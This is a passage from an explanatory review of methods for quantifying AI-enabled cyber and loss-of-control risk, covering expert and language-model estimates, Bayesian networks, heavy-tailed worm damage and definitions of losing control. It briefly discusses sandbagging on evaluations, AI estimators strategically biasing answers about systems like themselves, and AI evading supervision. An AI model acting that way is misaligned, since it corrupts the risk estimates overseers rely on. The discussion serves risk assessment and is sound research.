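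Skilled generalist forecasters are easier to find, and some match specialists on certain questions. Their track record comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether these forecasters can judge how much an AI would help with a particular technical step. SaferAI uses them to question the specialists' reasoning, which is sensible because that task requires skill with probabilities more than knowledge of malware.

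*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the same questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. Participants estimated the final risk directly instead of building it up from steps. This avoids the errors that come from multiplying probabilities, but it doesn't show where a safeguard would help most. Such estimates would also take a long time to check against events. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would still be a more than one in five chance of a century without such an epidemic.

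There is good evidence that language models can estimate benchmark scores accurately, but no such evidence for real attacks. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter for AI risk. Developers have released stronger models since the tests by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz. These may well estimate better, but finding out would require repeating the comparisons.

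On present evidence, language models could estimate the probabilities, since their answers stay close to those of the human experts. People could then concentrate on the quantities, where the models' answers differ more from the experts'. In the ransomware model, this would halve the experts' work, because the five attack steps account for 25 of the 50 estimates each expert had to give. Close agreement with nine experts is a modest standard, though, since the experts may be wrong.

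### AI estimating the risk of AI

The most basic objection to using language models as estimators is that they belong to the same family of systems whose risk they estimate, a problem Jackson and colleagues call circularity. A language model may share the blind spots of the system under assessment, or may have little information about abilities that appeared after its training. A more capable model might also recognise that its answer will affect how people treat systems like itself, and bias its answer as a result.

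Jackson and colleagues reply that this calls for checks rather than a ban, because there are too few human experts to do the work. They recommend testing the estimates against outside data, comparing several methods and keeping people in charge of the process. Human estimators can have a stake in the answer too, as employees of an AI company do. An analyst assessing one developer's model can also get estimates from another developer's model. Four of the five models in Lorenz and Fritz's tests were similarly accurate, which makes a quirk of one developer less likely but doesn't make a shared bias less likely, since the models learn from much the same text.

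SaferAI's estimators gave lower estimates than people did, which is consistent with the objection. But narrow ranges, ambiguous questions and scepticism about puzzles are enough to explain the difference, and nothing in the published reasoning suggests that the estimators lowered their answers strategically.

The reply is convincing for cyber misuse. Many of the estimates needed there concern people, such as how many gangs exist and how well companies patch their software, and analysts can check some of the estimates against incident records or uplift trials. For loss of control, a language model would have to judge how readily AI systems like itself evade supervision, and there is no record of past cases to check its answer against.

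## Steps that depend on one another, and defenders who adapt

Good estimates for every step can still give a wrong answer for the whole attack, because success at one step often changes the chances at the next. The exact rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, then by the chance of the third given that the first two succeeded, and so on:

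P(all n steps) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and a probability with such a condition is called a conditional probability. Two steps are independent if success at one does not change the probability of success at the other, so the analyst can drop the condition. The most common mistake is to drop it when the steps are dependent, and multiply each step's average success rate across all attackers.

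### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Suppose an attack has six steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 30% of the time, so the average success rate at each step is 60%. Multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. But the skilled half complete the attack 53.1% of the time (0.9⁶) and the unskilled half 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). The true success rate is the average of those two, 26.6%, nearly six times the 4.7% estimate.

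The averages mislead because unskilled attackers drop out early, so the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly skilled:

| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Chance of success, given earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% |

The conditional probabilities in the last column multiply to 26.6%. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates like these, so the arithmetic of their ransomware chain is sound. But conditional questions are hard to answer correctly. An expert who pictures a typical attacker at step five, rather than one who has completed the first four steps, will say 60%, when the right answer is 89%.

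The mistake distorts uplift as well as the level of risk:

| | Multiplying averages | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| AI raises unskilled attackers from 30% to 60% per step | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| AI raises skilled attackers from 90% to 95% per step | 6.0% | 36.8% |

Helping unskilled attackers raises the success rate by only 9%, because an attacker with a 60% chance at each step still fails about 20 times out of 21. Multiplying averages would give a near-quadrupling instead. Here AI that helps experts a little is worse than AI that helps novices a lot, but multiplying averages ranks them the other way round.

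Dependence between steps can also lower the overall chance of success, as in the earlier example of the careful and crude emails, where attackers who were good at one step were bad at the next. The number of attackers can also depend on the chance of success, since easier attacks should attract more people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this link. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 gangs succeeding 5% of the time, or strong, with 30 gangs succeeding 15% of the time. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives 2 successes per round of attempts, but the true average is 2.5.

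### Shared parents, copulas and leak terms

The most direct remedy is to include the common cause in the model. In the six-step example the cause is skill, so the analyst draws an arrow from skill to every step. The analyst then calculates the chance of a complete attack at each level of skill and averages the results. This requires 13 estimates instead of six: two for each step, and one for the share of attackers who are skilled.

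AI capability also affects several steps at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues account for some of this dependence by estimating every step on the assumption that the AI can solve a stated benchmark task. Their method doesn't account for the dependence that comes from differences between attackers, or between well and badly defended victims.

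Human skill may also be becoming less useful as a parent node. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. A model that sorted attackers by skill would have put this criminal in the 30% group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, likewise reports evidence from real attacks using AI against the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is. A better parent node would combine the attacker's skill with the quality of the AI available.

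Sometimes the analyst suspects that variables move together but cannot say why. A copula is a function that ties their distributions together without naming a cause. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, sets out the theorem behind it, due to Sklar, which states that any joint distribution F can be split into the separate distributions and a copula C:

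F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

To simulate the six-step attack, a computer would draw a number between 0 and 100 for each step, linked so that a low number for one step tends to come with low numbers for the others. A step succeeds if its number is below 60. One common way to link the numbers is a Gaussian copula. With a correlation of 0.56 between every pair, it gives the correct 45% chance that two steps both succeed, and about a 25% chance that all six do, close to the true 26.6%.

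That takes only one extra number, but nobody can observe it directly, and it could not have shown that helping novices and helping experts have such different effects. The type of copula also matters, because some types link extreme values more tightly than the Gaussian does, which is important for losses that strike many victims at once. Perrier applies the method to a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. An analyst can replace one stage's distribution with one for AI, or change the copula if AI makes the stages more likely to fail together.

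Murray and colleagues prefer shared parents and, for simplicity, used no copulas in their cyber models. Their preference seems right when the cause is known, because an analyst can look for evidence about skill but not about a correlation of 0.56.

Leak terms, which allow for routes that nobody listed, need the same care. The clinic example used a leak of 13.5% for every attacker. If the leak is 24% for skilled attackers and 3% for unskilled ones, the average is still 13.5%, but more of the intruders are skilled and likely to finish the attack.

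Separate routes may also pass through the same step. For example, ten ways into a network might each have a 30% chance of working and all lead to one step that succeeds 20% of the time. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities along each route, then combines the ten results as if they were independent, gets a 46% chance of overall success. The true figure is 19%, because the attack can't succeed more often than the shared step does. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating shared steps only once.

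All these remedies require more estimates, and not only for the 45 pairs among ten variables. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. That is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. If a variable and its three parents have four states each, the variable needs 192 probabilities, almost four times as many as each expert gave for the whole ransomware model.

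A shortcut called the noisy-OR gate assumes that each parent has its own separate chance of causing the outcome. The analyst combines these chances with a leak, which is the chance that the outcome occurs without any of the parents, using the same OR rule as for the two routes into the clinic. With ten parents, the analyst needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The shortcut fails when two causes work only in combination, such as a stolen password and a login page that requires only a password.

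### The Berkeley network

*Toward Risk Thresholds* (Jackson and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) starts from a threshold instead of an attack. Its sample threshold is that AI changes attackers' methods either faster than defenders can cope with or so sharply that the threat itself is different. The paper breaks this statement down into measurable variables. Each variable becomes a node with a small number of states, such as four levels of increase in phishing volume. The final node might have the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable".

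The case study covers phishing. The team names four ways in which AI may help attackers and pairs each with countermeasures:

| What AI may improve | Evidence on attackers | Evidence on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic messages and websites | Benchmarks; attempts to get past an AI's refusals | Tests of filters and of detectors for AI-made content |
| Targeting and personalisation | Benchmarks; reports on attackers' methods | Loss of detection accuracy on personalised messages; studies of staff training |
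| Automated infrastructure | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services | Time taken to contain an attack; how often firms update their detectors |
| Volume and scope | Past counts of phishing; attackers' access to strong AI | Refusal rates; the cost of defences and the chance that firms apply them properly |

One example network uses nodes such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" to estimate the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

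Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written without human help. The click rate was about the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. This increase is weaker evidence about AI, because the period began more than two years before ChatGPT was released and many other things changed during it.

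A small invented network shows how these findings could fit together. Suppose AI writes 30% of phishing emails and 25% of firms have an AI-based filter. The click rates come from the experiment, and the AI-based filter's miss rate is close to the one measured there, but the miss rates for conventional filters are made up.

| Email | Filter | Filter misses it | Employee clicks if it arrives | Both |
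|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Conventional | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| AI-written | Conventional | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| Ordinary | AI-based | 3% | 12% | 0.4% |
| AI-written | AI-based | 3% | 54% | 1.6% |

Weighting the rows by how common they are gives a 7.5% chance that an email leads to a click. If new reports show that AI writes 60% of phishing emails, the analyst changes that one number and the chance of a click rises to 13.1%. If instead 75% of firms adopt the AI-based filter, the chance falls to 3.0%. The analyst can also work backward, as with the clinic's stolen password. Once an employee has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the email rises from 30% to 82%.

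New evidence can also correct the numbers in the table. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. The more confident the expert, the higher the number. Suppose experts say that conventional filters miss 50% of AI-written emails, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of 20 emails. A test then finds that the filters miss 16 out of 80. The new estimate is (10 + 16) / (20 + 80), or 26%. If the analyst had given the experts' estimate the weight of 200 emails, the new estimate would be 41%. The choice of weight matters a lot until there is plenty of data, and experts' stated confidence is a poor guide to what the weight should be.

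### What the two methods can answer

SaferAI's method also uses a Bayesian network, but mainly to combine the steps of a chosen attack. The Berkeley team uses one to represent the conditions that make attacks more or less dangerous, so the two methods suit different questions.

| Question | SaferAI's scenario models | The Berkeley network |
|---|---|---|
| How much will this kind of attack cost per year? | Gives a range in dollars | Would need extra nodes for attempts and losses |
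| Has the risk crossed a stated limit? | Compares estimated losses with the limit | Gives the probability directly |
| What if defences improve? | Needs new estimates for the affected steps | Changes the state of a defence node |
| What does a higher benchmark score imply? | Uses experts' estimates for several levels of capability | Has no standard method yet |

SaferAI's models are much more developed than the Berkeley proposal, with estimates for nine scenarios. The proposal is clearer about defences, whereas SaferAI's experts have to keep them in mind as they estimate each step.

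When data are scarce, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation both work out the consequences of people's guesses. Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks cope better because Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical datasets, but this overstates the difference. Murray and colleagues run Monte Carlo simulations inside a Bayesian network, using ranges estimated by experts. The Berkeley team accepts that there may be too little data to fill a complex network and expects finding numbers for the nodes to be the most laborious part of the work.

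### When defenders respond

Both methods usually describe a fixed moment, but attackers and defenders react to each other. Attackers adopt a technique, defenders block it, attackers move on to another, and defenders may then relax. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain this feedback loop because its arrows must never lead back to where they started.

The network can't contain loops because of how it calculates probabilities. It finds the probability of each combination of values by multiplying each variable's probability given its parents. Suppose attackers use a method exactly when defenders don't block it, and defenders block it exactly when attackers use it. If each variable is the other's parent, all four combinations of "use" and "block" get a probability of zero, when they should add up to 1.

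Giving each variable a date removes the contradiction, because all the arrows then point forward in time. For example, attackers use the method in January, defenders block it in February in response, and attackers drop it in March. These networks are called dynamic. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) contrasts them with static networks, which leave out changes over time.

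The order of events can matter as much as the events themselves. In the phishing example, AI-written emails rose from 30% to 60% of the total, and the chance of a click rose from 7.5% to 13.1%. If 60% of firms then adopt the AI-based filter, the chance returns to 7.5%. A static model of the end of the year would show no change in risk. But if attackers switched in January and defenders took six months to adopt the filter, the chance of a click would average 10.3% over the year. Developers need a model that includes such delays when deciding whether to give defenders a new AI three months before everyone else.

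The drawback is again the number of estimates. Ten variables over 12 months make 120 nodes. An analyst can use the same probabilities every month only if the way attackers and defenders respond to each other stays the same, and must still estimate how quickly each side reacts. There is little evidence on reaction times when both sides use AI.

Some models calculate the defender's best response instead of estimating what the defender will do. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) links a network of vulnerabilities, equipment and possible failures to a program that selects countermeasures. This is useful for an operator who controls the defences of one plant, but less useful for predicting what thousands of firms will do, since many of them won't choose the best option.

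Agent-based simulation gives each simulated attacker and defender a set of rules and lets them interact. For example, a gang might switch to smaller firms when large ones improve their filters, and the firms might spend more on security after a neighbour is hit. The simulation can handle feedback loops because each participant reacts to what the others have already done. But the results depend on the rules, and different sets of rules may fit the limited data equally well.

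The easiest option is to keep the model static and rebuild it often. Murray and colleagues chose a static network because they were looking only one year ahead and had little data. They also avoid steps whose outcome would change the attack's path, which makes it hard to represent an intruder who fails and tries something else. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report a worry that the field lacks the staff to keep models up to date. Language models could produce new estimates quickly, but people would still have to check whether the attack steps had changed.

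Rebuilding the model often is probably enough for yearly estimates of a familiar attack. But rebuilding corrects the model only after conditions have changed, so decisions about timing require a dynamic network, even a crude one with three or four variables.

### Running several models

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions need different ones. A regulator checking a limit needs precision close to that limit, whereas a company choosing between safeguards needs to know how each one interrupts an attack.

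The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is right, so analysts can compare or combine the results of different models. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, a method used in weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose one model predicts that an AI will complete a simulated attack 40% of the time and another predicts 10%. With equal weights, the combined prediction is 25%. If the AI then succeeds in four attempts out of ten, that result is about 22 times as likely under the first model as under the second. The first model's weight rises to 96% and the combined prediction to 39%.

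This works only if there are results to learn from. Cyber ranges can supply results for parts of an attack, but there are none for loss of control, so the weights there would stay where the analyst first set them.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that models can be useful if they give different loss estimates but rank the safeguards in the same order. That is often true, but the six-step example shows how it can fail. Two teams that multiplied averages would wrongly agree that AI for novices was the greater danger. Agreement is better evidence when the models differ in structure, for instance when one includes attackers' skill and the other does not.

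The existing models are not very independent of one another. Heiding, whose experiment informs the Berkeley case study, also worked on Murray and colleagues' cyber models, and members of both teams wrote the workshop paper together. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios rely on the same two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues warn that if tests fail to bring out an AI's full ability, whether because the testers made too little effort or because the AI deliberately performed badly (sandbagging), every model that uses those tests will underestimate the risk. They expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other input in a network that included it. More models built on the same scores would not reveal the problem, but a second team trying to get better results from the same AI might.

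## Estimating severity when a few events cause most of the harm

In the equation N × A × P × H, H represents severity as a single number, the average harm from a successful attack. An average works well for ransomware against small firms, because no victim can lose much more than a small firm is worth, but it works badly for attacks that usually cost little and occasionally cost billions.

### Average harm, uncertainty and exceedance

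A risk model can report the average annual harm, the analyst's uncertainty about that average, or the exceedance probability, the chance that harm in a given year exceeds a stated amount. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same accounting program, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and costs every firm $1 million. The average annual harm is $100 million, and an analyst who knows that the chance is exactly 1% has no uncertainty about this average. But in any given year the firms have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, so the exceedance probability for $1 billion is 1%.

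In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues offer two kinds of output without separating them. One is an exceedance probability, the chance that annual cyber damage exceeds a stated sum. The other is a claim about the average, such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Their models support only the second kind, because their experts' ranges express uncertainty about each average, not variation between attacks. For ransomware against small firms, their 90% interval ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The 5% chance of exceeding $1.7 billion applies to the expected annual loss, not to the loss in any particular year, which could be far higher.

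A company that pays for a safeguard every year can compare the cost with the average annual loss, but a government deciding how large an emergency fund to keep needs the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses will be greater than a given amount. Averaging over years also assumes that good years can make up for a bad one, which would not be true of an irreversible loss of control.

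### A Pareto example

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when rare, very large events make up much of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)ᵅ

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower exponent α makes large losses more common. With m = $1 million and α = 1.2:

mean = αm / (α − 1) = $1.2 million / 0.2 = $6 million

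P(X > $1 billion) = (1 / 1,000)¹·² = 0.00025, or about one in 4,000

share of the mean from losses above $1 billion = (1 / 1,000)⁰·² = 0.25

Half of these events cost less than $1.8 million, but one event in 4,000 supplies a quarter of the mean.

If 100 such events happen each year, the average annual harm is $600 million. The total falls below that in about five years out of six, and about one year in 40 includes an event that costs more than $1 billion. Events that large account for a quarter of the risk, but an analyst with complete records for 30 years would have a 47% chance of finding none.

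Damage can take this shape when it grows by doubling. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. Suppose a worm has done $1 million of damage and has a 43.5% chance at each stage of doubling the damage before somebody stops it. After ten doublings the damage is just over $1 billion, and the chance of getting that far is about one in 4,100, almost the same as in the Pareto example. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) expect worm damage to have a heavy tail because worms spread exponentially.

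### Cutting off the tail

An expert who is asked for the "highest plausible" loss may reasonably leave out a one-in-250 event. If the analyst then treats that answer as a maximum, the model gives any larger loss zero probability. The table shows the effect on the Pareto example, whose true mean is $6 million.

| Highest loss allowed | Events that would exceed it | Mean after dropping those events | Mean of a PERT curve with this maximum |
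|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | $4.5 million | $168 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 250 | $3.6 million | $17.5 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 16 | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |

The last column uses PERT, the bounded curve that Murray and colleagues fit to experts' estimates of quantities such as damage. Its mean follows the earlier rule of thumb, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, so a sixth of the highest value goes into the mean, however unlikely that value is. With a maximum of $31 million, the PERT mean matches the true mean only by coincidence, because the curve excludes losses above $31 million, which account for half of the true mean.

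When an expert is less than fully confident, Murray and colleagues let the curve extend beyond the expert's highest plausible value, but it still has an upper limit. They use the curve for uncertainty about the average loss, not for the losses from individual attacks, and a bounded curve can be reasonable for that. But an expert asked for average damage may picture an ordinary attack and leave out the rare disaster. An expert who considered only losses below $100 million would put the average at $3.6 million, and no range around that figure would show that larger losses had been left out.

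### What to count

The ransom can be the smallest part of the harm from a ransomware attack. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded payment. Victims paid only about $250,000, but Halstead and Righetti put the total damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. Most of the harm came from recovery and lost business.

Knock-on losses can exceed those of the direct victims. NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. Halstead and Righetti rely on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that eight large firms outside Ukraine reported $1.8 billion in direct losses and that customers further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in profits. A model that counted only the losses of infected firms would have missed four-fifths of the combined total.

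Adding up firms' losses overstates the cost to society, because when a customer switches to a rival firm, the victim's loss is partly the rival's gain. However, the study also missed some losses, because it left out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. A second method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to the national economy, gives $2.6 billion. Estimates for older worms vary even more. At a 2003 congressional hearing, the figures for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. An analyst who fits a tail to past losses has to rely on estimates this uncertain.

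Converting all harm to dollars, as Murray and colleagues do, makes scenarios easy to compare. But a dollar lost matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In 2017, income per person in Ukraine was 10 to 20 times lower than in other countries that NotPetya hit. Halstead and Righetti think most of the dollar losses fell outside Ukraine, but most of the welfare loss may have fallen inside it.

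Deaths are even harder to put in dollars, because somebody has to choose a value for each death. Wisakanto and colleagues start their "severe" band at 700 deaths or $7 billion, which implies $10 million per death, while a legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million. If an attack on a hospital network does $50 million of damage and kills 30 people, the total is $350 million at the lower value and $650 million at the higher one. That $300 million difference is larger than any likely error in the damage estimate. It is better to report deaths and dollars separately, and to let whoever has to weigh one against the other choose the value.

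### When one flaw hits thousands of victims

Suppose the 10,000 firms from the earlier example use different accounting programs, so that each has a separate 1% chance of losing $1 million. The average annual harm is still $100 million, but the total now falls between $70 million and $130 million in almost every year. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average damage gives $100 million in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether the firms face a fairly steady loss or a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

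WannaCry and NotPetya were of the second type. Each worm was one attack with hundreds of thousands of victims. Both exploited a flaw in Windows using tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked in April 2017.

Multiplication can also give the wrong average, because harm per victim changes with the number of victims. WannaCry infections doubled about every 1.2 hours until a researcher found a way to halt the worm, seven hours after it began. Extending that growth for another 12 hours, at a constant cost per infected computer, gives damage of $2.2 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because defenders would have disconnected and repaired their machines, and the worm would have run short of new victims. Costs would also have grown more slowly than infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have closed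 for the day. They conclude that worst-case versions of the two worms might have caused about $100 billion of damage in 2017.

Insurers have to consider simultaneous losses because pooling works only if their customers don't all claim in the same year. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a worm that spreads by email and encrypts files. It grouped the world's companies by sector and size, scored each sector's vulnerability and estimated how many firms and computers the worm would reach. It then added the cost of cleaning each machine and the lost business, and applied a multiplier for harm to other firms. Halstead and Righetti report the results for three scenarios. These are the mildest and the most severe:

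| | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 613,000 |
| Lost output and consumption | $50 billion | $112 billion |
| Cleaning up computers | $8 billion | $18 billion |
| Extortion payments | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Knock-on losses | $26 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $193 billion |

The totals in Lloyd's scenarios come to less than $3,000 per infected computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti could not determine how Lloyd's calculated its figures for business interruption. Lloyd's describes the scenarios as unlikely but plausible without giving probabilities, so an analyst would have to assign them before using the scenarios to estimate average harm.

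### Worms built with AI

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), try to estimate such a probability. They ask how much the economic risk from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya would rise if AI let many more people develop "elite exploits". An elite exploit breaks into very widely used software, works even if the victim makes no mistake, and gives the attacker extensive control.

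Severity estimates have little precedent to draw on. A dataset of major cyberattacks since 1998 includes 17 worms, but only four damaged data, and only two of those, WannaCry and NotPetya, came after 2009. Two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply about a 13% chance of one each year and an average annual loss on the order of $1 billion. Individual hackers often released worms before 2005 but largely stopped as software became harder to break into, which suggests that they lacked the ability more than the will. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat elite exploits as the main bottleneck.

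They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, C is the probability that a member could launch such a worm within a year. W is the probability that at least one member would be willing to, if able. D is the damage:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − C₁W₁) × … × (1 − C₅W₅)

expected damage = P(attack) × D

The model covers only the first attack in a year, because that attack might lead to better defences or to imitators. D is the paper's own estimate, mostly a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, though the lower end is $1 billion in one place.

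For C and W, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the 33 people invited, eight experts and 13 forecasters answered the first round in mid-2025, and four experts and 13 forecasters answered the second that winter. Participants read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' estimates. The table gives each group's median answer for W.

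| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and other organised groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Capable states, such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

All the medians imply that at least one lone hacker would probably be willing, although individual answers varied widely. But the medians for C are close to zero for lone hackers without better AI, so the present risk depends on groups and states, where the medians for W differ most. Combining each column with the same people's medians for C gives a yearly chance of attack of about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the forecasters.

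The survey also asked directly about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The medians were about 12% for the experts and 5% for the forecasters, well below the figures calculated from C and W. The $10 billion minimum and the change in the panel between rounds may explain part of the gap. Halstead and Righetti included direct questions because such a gap may also mean that respondents don't accept the model's structure.

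Participants then considered a world in which a study finds that AI lets a quarter of professional lone hackers develop elite exploits with three months of work. By default, anyone can download the AI, and it has no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, forecasters | 5% | 15% |
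| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The risk model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first attack, with wide intervals. The median participant thought safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk, but participants disagreed widely about how much.

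The model probably underestimates uplift because it assumes that all members of a class are equally capable, so "a quarter of lone hackers can do it" becomes a 25% chance that all of them can. Suppose C for this class rises to 2%, which is the 25% multiplied by the authors' 8% estimate for completing the rest of the work, and nothing else changes. With W at 85%, the class has a 1.7% chance of launching an attack. But an 85% chance that at least one person is willing implies an average of about 1.9 willing people a year. If each has an independent 2% chance of being capable, the chance of an attack is 3.7%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

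The report lists other limits. It surveyed a small number of experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. The questions concern hypothetical events, so nobody can score the answers, and participants had no chance to discuss their estimates. The report counts only economic harm and leaves out worms that rewrite themselves as they spread. Its formula also gives defenders no benefit from AI, although the report predicts that they will start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software tested with AI replaces older versions.

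The survey also predates Claude Mythos. The median expert expected the AI advance in the early 2030s, and the median forecaster expected it around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that an AI at the level of Mythos, released without safeguards, would already meet their definition of the advance. The estimates that assume the advance has happened are therefore more relevant now, although there is no more evidence to support them than when the survey was done.

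### Guessing at the tail

Halstead and Righetti find their participants' baseline totals of $10 billion and $15 billion a year implausible, because the historical average is about a tenth of that. They argue that smaller worms cannot make up the difference if the largest attacks cause most of the harm. However, a small chance of a much larger worm could make up the difference. The median expert gave a 20% chance that damage in 2026 would fall between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% chance that it would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we use the midpoint of each range, the first adds $110 million to expected annual damage and the second adds $5.2 billion. The historical record cannot rule out the 0.095% estimate, because even if it is right, there is a 98% chance of seeing no such year in 16.

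The record cannot support it either, and this is the main objection to tail estimates. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 by intuition, yet the choice changes the average by billions of dollars. Fitting a curve doesn't remove the problem. In the Pareto example, a small change in the exponent moves the mean a long way, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite:

| Exponent | Mean | Part from losses up to $1 billion | Part from losses above $1 billion |
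|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11.0 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 1.2 | $6.0 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.3 | $4.3 million | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |

Analysts who report only what the data support, and so leave out the tail, are in effect estimating it at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion has this effect, since it excludes the trillion-dollar losses to which their participants gave about one chance in 1,000. They have reasons for the limit, including the Lloyd's scenarios and improvements in security since 2017, but it is still a judgement. They defend quantification in general on similar grounds, arguing that the alternative is intuition, which is just as open to bias and harder for others to examine. They accept, though, that numbers can make an estimate seem more certain than the evidence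 warrants.

As the reply shows, analysts can't avoid a judgement about the tail, but their judgements may still be poor. They should therefore report the two parts of the average separately, as in the table. Across the three exponents, the part from losses up to $1 billion varies by a factor of about 1.5, and the part from larger losses by a factor of ten. If a safeguard is worth its cost on the first part alone, funders can pay for it without settling the argument about the tail. If it is worth its cost only with an exponent of 1.1, they should know that they are relying on a guess about the tail.

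## Estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system

Analysts can extrapolate worm damage from a few large past events, but there has been no catastrophic loss of control to extrapolate from. Estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 range from about 1% to 77%, in part because forecasters disagree both about AI and about what counts as losing control.

### What counts as losing control

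The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". Some researchers go further and reserve the term for permanent loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses on whether the operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

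*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more narrowly and considers only AI that a developer uses inside its own organisation. Under this definition, the developer has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

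Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works for Apollo and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their cost in dollars. The team then proposed three degrees:

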